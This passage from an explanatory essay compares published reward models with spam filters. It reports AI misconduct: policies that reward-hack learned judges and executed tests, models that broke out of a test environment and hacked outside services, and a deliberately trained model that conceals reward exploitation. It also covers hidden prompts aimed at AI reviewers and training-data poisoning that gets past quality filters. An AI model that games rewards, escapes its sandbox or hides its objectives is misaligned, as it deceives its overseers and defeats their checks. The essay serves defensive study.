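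Publishers could also date each version and issue a public notice when someone finds a serious flaw. Software already has a system for this. The Proofpoint entry has a permanent number, lists the affected versions as those up to 8 September 2019, and links to the company's advice. A similar notice for a reward model could describe the pattern the model overrates, list the affected versions and name a replacement. NVIDIA has released successive judges, but publishers don't seem to regularly withdraw reward models with a warning.

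Such a notice also describes the flaw to attackers. But a developer who downloaded the model a year ago may have no other way to learn that its scores are unsafe to train on.

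## What does the spam record predict, and where does the comparison fail?

The history of spam and malware evasion suggests five predictions about published reward models. Some mainly concern outsiders, who want their own text or data to score well, and others mainly concern policies in training.

| Prediction | What would count against it | Status for reward models |
|---|---|---|
| New high-scoring flaws appear soon after each release or patch | A patched model that holds out for a long time against new kinds of attack | Supported |
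| Retraining raises the cost of an attack without ending attacks | A retrained model that no outside team can beat, even with a large budget | Supported |
| Downloaded copies stay exploitable because nobody can patch them centrally | Most users moving to each new version within weeks | Mixed |
| Reliable systems come to depend on signals that the optimized party cannot write, such as executed tests | Long training runs on a learned judge alone that go as well as runs with tests | Mixed |
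| Widely shared defaults draw the most exploitation | Attackers exploiting obscure scorers as often as popular ones | Untested |

### How the predictions hold up

Within a few months of SpamAssassin 2.50's release, spammers were forging the headers it rewarded, and Hotmail's new filtering techniques could lose their advantage within a week. Policies in training adapt quickly too. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that a policy had exploited, another soon replaced it. Sword Health's policy developed new habits once the reward model had learned to penalize the old ones.

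It is less clear how quickly outsiders find flaws. Researchers have beaten most of the published reward models they have seriously attacked, but they choose when to start, so a paper's date is a poor guide to how long a flaw took to find. Some judges may also be exceptions. xVerify and Qwen3.8-27B accepted almost none of the known empty answers, though nobody has reported searching for new ones that fool either model.

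The second prediction has better evidence for reward models than for spam filters. Lowd and Meek's retrained filters recovered, but the spammer in that test never looked for new words. Tamber and colleagues attacked their retrained reward models, and the masked-model search took longer but still nearly always succeeded. None of the 20 training runs with Li and colleagues' hardened judge collapsed, so the added difficulty can be enough to protect a run.

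Conventional software is a more hopeful precedent, because patching has made it much harder to attack. The research nonprofit FAR.AI considered this precedent in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most attackers can no longer find a flaw that gives them remote control of a major operating system, but FAR.AI knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. It had trained an opponent that beat even a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo in 97% of games. Training that opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

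The third prediction is partly true by definition, since a downloaded file doesn't change. Cylance could send its patch automatically to every copy that connected to its servers, and a reward model's publisher has no such connection. But users can repair their own copies. Li and colleagues hardened several downloaded judges, much as mail administrators adjusted SpamAssassin's scores. The harm from old copies depends on how many developers still train with them, which is unknown.

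Spam filters came to use sender reputation and authentication alongside the text, although no study isolated how much these helped. After the Cylance bypass, the CERT Coordination Center similarly advised antivirus developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning. For language models, NVIDIA uses hidden tests on software engineering tasks. Ackermann and colleagues' larger policy did far better when a program checked its answers than when it trained against a judge without a penalty.

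But executed tests also have flaws. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes models that exploited tests with inadequate coverage. After fine-tuning on examples of such exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B found about 35% of the exploits across 13 unfamiliar types when prompted to look for them. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still exploited the tests in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

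A policy that can use a computer may also be able to reach the answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (Beren, 2026) discusses an incident in which OpenAI's models were given tasks with necessary files missing. The models broke out of their test environment and hacked outside services that might have had the answers. A verifier that checks only the final answer can't distinguish a stolen answer from one the policy worked out. An executed test is therefore a reliable signal only if the policy can't read or change what the test depends on. Some tasks, such as counselling, can't be checked by executing a test.

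Two of the largest spam services ran SpamAssassin, and one of its developers blamed the project's popularity for the failure of rules that gave credit to legitimate mail. This fits the fifth prediction, but SpamAssassin was also free and easy to run, which would have made it convenient to test against even with fewer users. Researchers have repeatedly attacked Skywork's reward models, but they have good reason to choose well-known targets, which let others compare results. Popularity affects only how many training runs share a reward model's flaw, not whether a policy exploits it, since the policy trains against whichever model the developer picked.

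### What a spammer can do that a policy cannot

Spam has to persuade someone and malware has to run, but a policy's answer only has to score well, so the range of possible attacks is much larger. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{10{,}000}$ possible answers of 2,048 tokens. Almost all of them are gibberish, but in the TOMPA attack, some of the gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers.

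A policy's outputs cover very little of this range, because training can only reinforce what the policy already writes occasionally. A pattern also has to succeed many times before it takes hold. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for a pattern before that happened. In a separate check, they used a judge built to accept every answer without a boxed result, and exploitation still began only at step 150, after about 300 accepted answers. By contrast, a spammer with a private copy of SpamAssassin needed only one message that passed, and could then send millions of copies.

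There is an exception when outsiders contribute to the training itself. In decentralized training, several computers generate answers to the same prompts and share them. Each participant's model learns from the shared collection, which can include text it would never have written itself. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen) showed that malicious participants can poison the other models through the answers they share. This was a research demonstration, and most developers don't train this way.

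The developer also has far more control over a policy than an email provider has over a spammer. A developer can stop the run, replace the judge, choose easier prompts, strengthen the KL penalty or return to an earlier checkpoint, which erases what the policy has learned since. An email provider can't erase what spammers have learned. But the developer has to notice the problem first, and Moya and colleagues proved that training records alone can't always reveal it. Researchers at FAR.AI add that a policy may exploit a reward model faster than people can correct it, even if they keep supplying new feedback.

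Spammers also come back after a filter changes because they still want to sell something. An ordinary policy stops searching for flaws when training ends, although it keeps the habits it has learned. Some models might keep searching. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model that exploits reward models' biases and conceals that it is doing so. They trained it to do this so that others could test methods for detecting hidden objectives. It is therefore evidence that such a model is possible, but not that ordinary training produces one.

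Reliable labels can be harder to get for reward models than for spam filters. Most people can recognize spam at a glance, so Hotmail could use volunteers to label messages. Beren points out that a policy can get unlimited feedback from the reward model, while the reward model depends on a limited supply of human judgments about what is good. This limit hardly matters for gibberish, which anyone can label, but it matters a great deal for a legal answer with a missing caveat, which takes an expert to label. Retraining should therefore be a weaker defence against plausible errors than it was against spam.

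Outsiders have none of a policy's limitations, and the publisher can't roll back what they have learned. Many of them still need readable text, as spammers do. So the spam record is a much better guide to outsiders than to policies in training.

### Is reward hacking an attack?

Direct comparisons between reward models and spam filters are hard to find, but several authors treat reward hacking as a security problem. Tamber and colleagues call the policy an "adaptive adversary", and Beigi and colleagues criticize existing defences as mostly static.

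FAR.AI gives the clearest reason for this view. RLHF partly trains the policy to exploit the reward model, so FAR.AI rates the policy's incentive to do so as high and its ability as medium. The incentive is weaker when a tool only evaluates a model and its results don't affect training. FAR.AI also acknowledges that the "adversary" may just be gradient descent, which it calls relatively stupid.

Beren thinks "hacking" is the wrong word, because the policy finds the maximum of the reward it was given. No signal marks the solution as unwelcome, and training makes it more likely. On this view the fault lies in the reward, which doesn't match what the developer wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise treats reward hacking as a structural instability that comes from training large models on an imperfect substitute for human values.

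The disagreement matters in practice because the security view tends to lead to finding flaws and patching them. Beren expects manual patching to fail eventually, since people would be fixing flaws one at a time while the optimization that finds them keeps growing. Beren thinks training the reward model and the policy against each other would help for a while, until the reward model ran short of human judgments.

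Beren also proposes removing some of the pressure to cheat, by letting a model appeal when a task is impossible. The model would have to supply evidence, such as proof that a file is missing, and state the probability $p$ that the appeal will succeed. A separate verifier would decide the appeal and pass hard cases to stronger verifiers or a human. The model would then pay a penalty of

$$(p - o)^2$$

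where $o$ is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. A model that believes its appeal has a 30% chance would expect a penalty of 0.21 if it said so, and 0.57 if it claimed 90%. Exaggerating would cost it reward. There would also have to be a penalty for failing to appeal when the task really was impossible, or the model might never do so.

Beren calls the idea speculative and reports no test of it. Still, it illustrates a difference from spam, because a developer sets the policy's rewards, while an email provider doesn't control what spammers earn. The misspecification view seems right for an ordinary policy in training, and the security view seems right for outsiders. A security test can still find a flaw that a policy will later exploit, even if the policy doesn't intend an attack.

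### Have outsiders gamed published scorers for gain?

There seems to be no documented case of someone searching a published reward model for bad text that scores well and then profiting from it. This is weak evidence of safety, because few public reward models are used to decide who gets paid, and anyone who found a profitable flaw would have good reason to keep quiet. Research on attacks is plentiful by comparison. For their survey of the security of language-model judges, Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works and reviewed 45 in detail.

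However, people have gamed other public scoring systems for money. One example comes from Bittensor, a network that pays participants in cryptocurrency for AI work. In *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism* (Schilbe), an operator describes a contest for the best shopping agent, where the test problems and the submitted code were public. Within weeks, the leading agents were looking up stored answers instead of shopping. Their recorded reasoning was the single word "Processing," and they scored over 90%.

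The operators began scanning submissions for stored answers, and some competitors then disguised the product numbers with a simple cipher. Schilbe concluded that determined cheats would always adapt faster than detection. The contest now makes its final selection with problems that no competitor has seen, and a language model judges whether each agent's reasoning is genuine. In the first three rounds, agents that did well on the public problems generally did well on the hidden ones too. This evidence comes from the operators themselves and covers a very short period, and competitors can now try to fool the new judge as well.

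Elsewhere on Bittensor, Subnet 1 paid participants for answers from language models, and its scoring formula at one time gave a weight of 0.6 to a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. One participant said the way to earn more was to fine-tune a model on the answers marked as better in the reward model's training data, or to find an existing model that already scored well. The participant collected 1,000 prompts from the network's logs and gathered other people's models to choose from. To earn money, the participant was optimizing against a published reward model, but nothing suggests that the resulting answers were bad.

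Macrocosmos' *SN1, Apex* concludes that a more complex scoring method is more likely to be exploited. Schilbe's advice to use several independent defences is still compatible with this if each additional check can reject an entry outright, instead of adding to one total that participants can maximize.

The best-documented attempts to fool a language-model judge are from academic peer review. Jacobs reports in *Researchers are hiding prompts in academic papers to manipulate AI peer review* that the newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers from 14 institutions in eight countries. Invisible text in spam works the same way, because the software reads words that a human reader never sees. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the machine-learning conference ICML compares hiding such instructions to bribing a reviewer. The statement calls it misconduct even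 though ICML 2025 forbade reviewers to use language models for their reviews.

Some reviewers do break such rules. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 reviewers connected with them had violated its policy on language models. Conferences have also started to look for hidden prompts. The Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) quotes an author whose paper a major conference rejected for containing one. None of these accounts shows that a hidden prompt got a paper accepted. Authors who hid prompts couldn't have known which model a reviewer might use, so they were guessing, much like the spammers who added innocent words without access to the filter.

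Outsiders have also tried to get text past the filters that select training data, though for sabotage rather than profit. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied Poison Fountain, a service that supplies deliberately faulty text and code for websites to show to AI companies' crawlers. They sampled 322 of its documents and found errors in 68%. The FineWeb-Edu classifier, a public model that rates web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, still gave the service's text an average of 1.21, compared with 1.14 for ordinary text from the FineWeb dataset. Both averages are far below the usual cut-off of 3, so the classifier would probably reject most of the faulty text. Another public classifier, from the DCLM project, rated 42.6% of the service's text as good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English web pages.

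The likely reason is that Poison Fountain's text resembles technical documentation. There is no evidence that its developer tuned it against either classifier. The developer did announce 11 new versions between February and June 2026, and each took effect on participating websites without action by their owners. In this case the attacker can update centrally, while the published classifiers do not change.

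Common Crawl, the web archive behind many training datasets, stored 564 distinct documents from Poison Fountain and two "tarpits", which trap crawlers in endless generated pages. One tarpit page also appeared in FineWeb, whose filters consist of hand-written rules. In a reconstruction of another tarpit, adding a full stop to each paragraph raised the share of pages that passed those rules from 16.4% to 91.9%. An outsider may not need their own website. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines whether people can get text into training data by adding it to ordinary sites they don't own.

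Changing a document's style can be enough to get it past a quality filter. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. On the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two from NVIDIA, about 5% to 7% of the documents rose from a score of 2 or less to pass the cut-off of 3. The researchers warn that people could use this to promote an agenda through training data. An advertiser could try the same thing, testing each rewrite on a downloaded classifier before putting it online.
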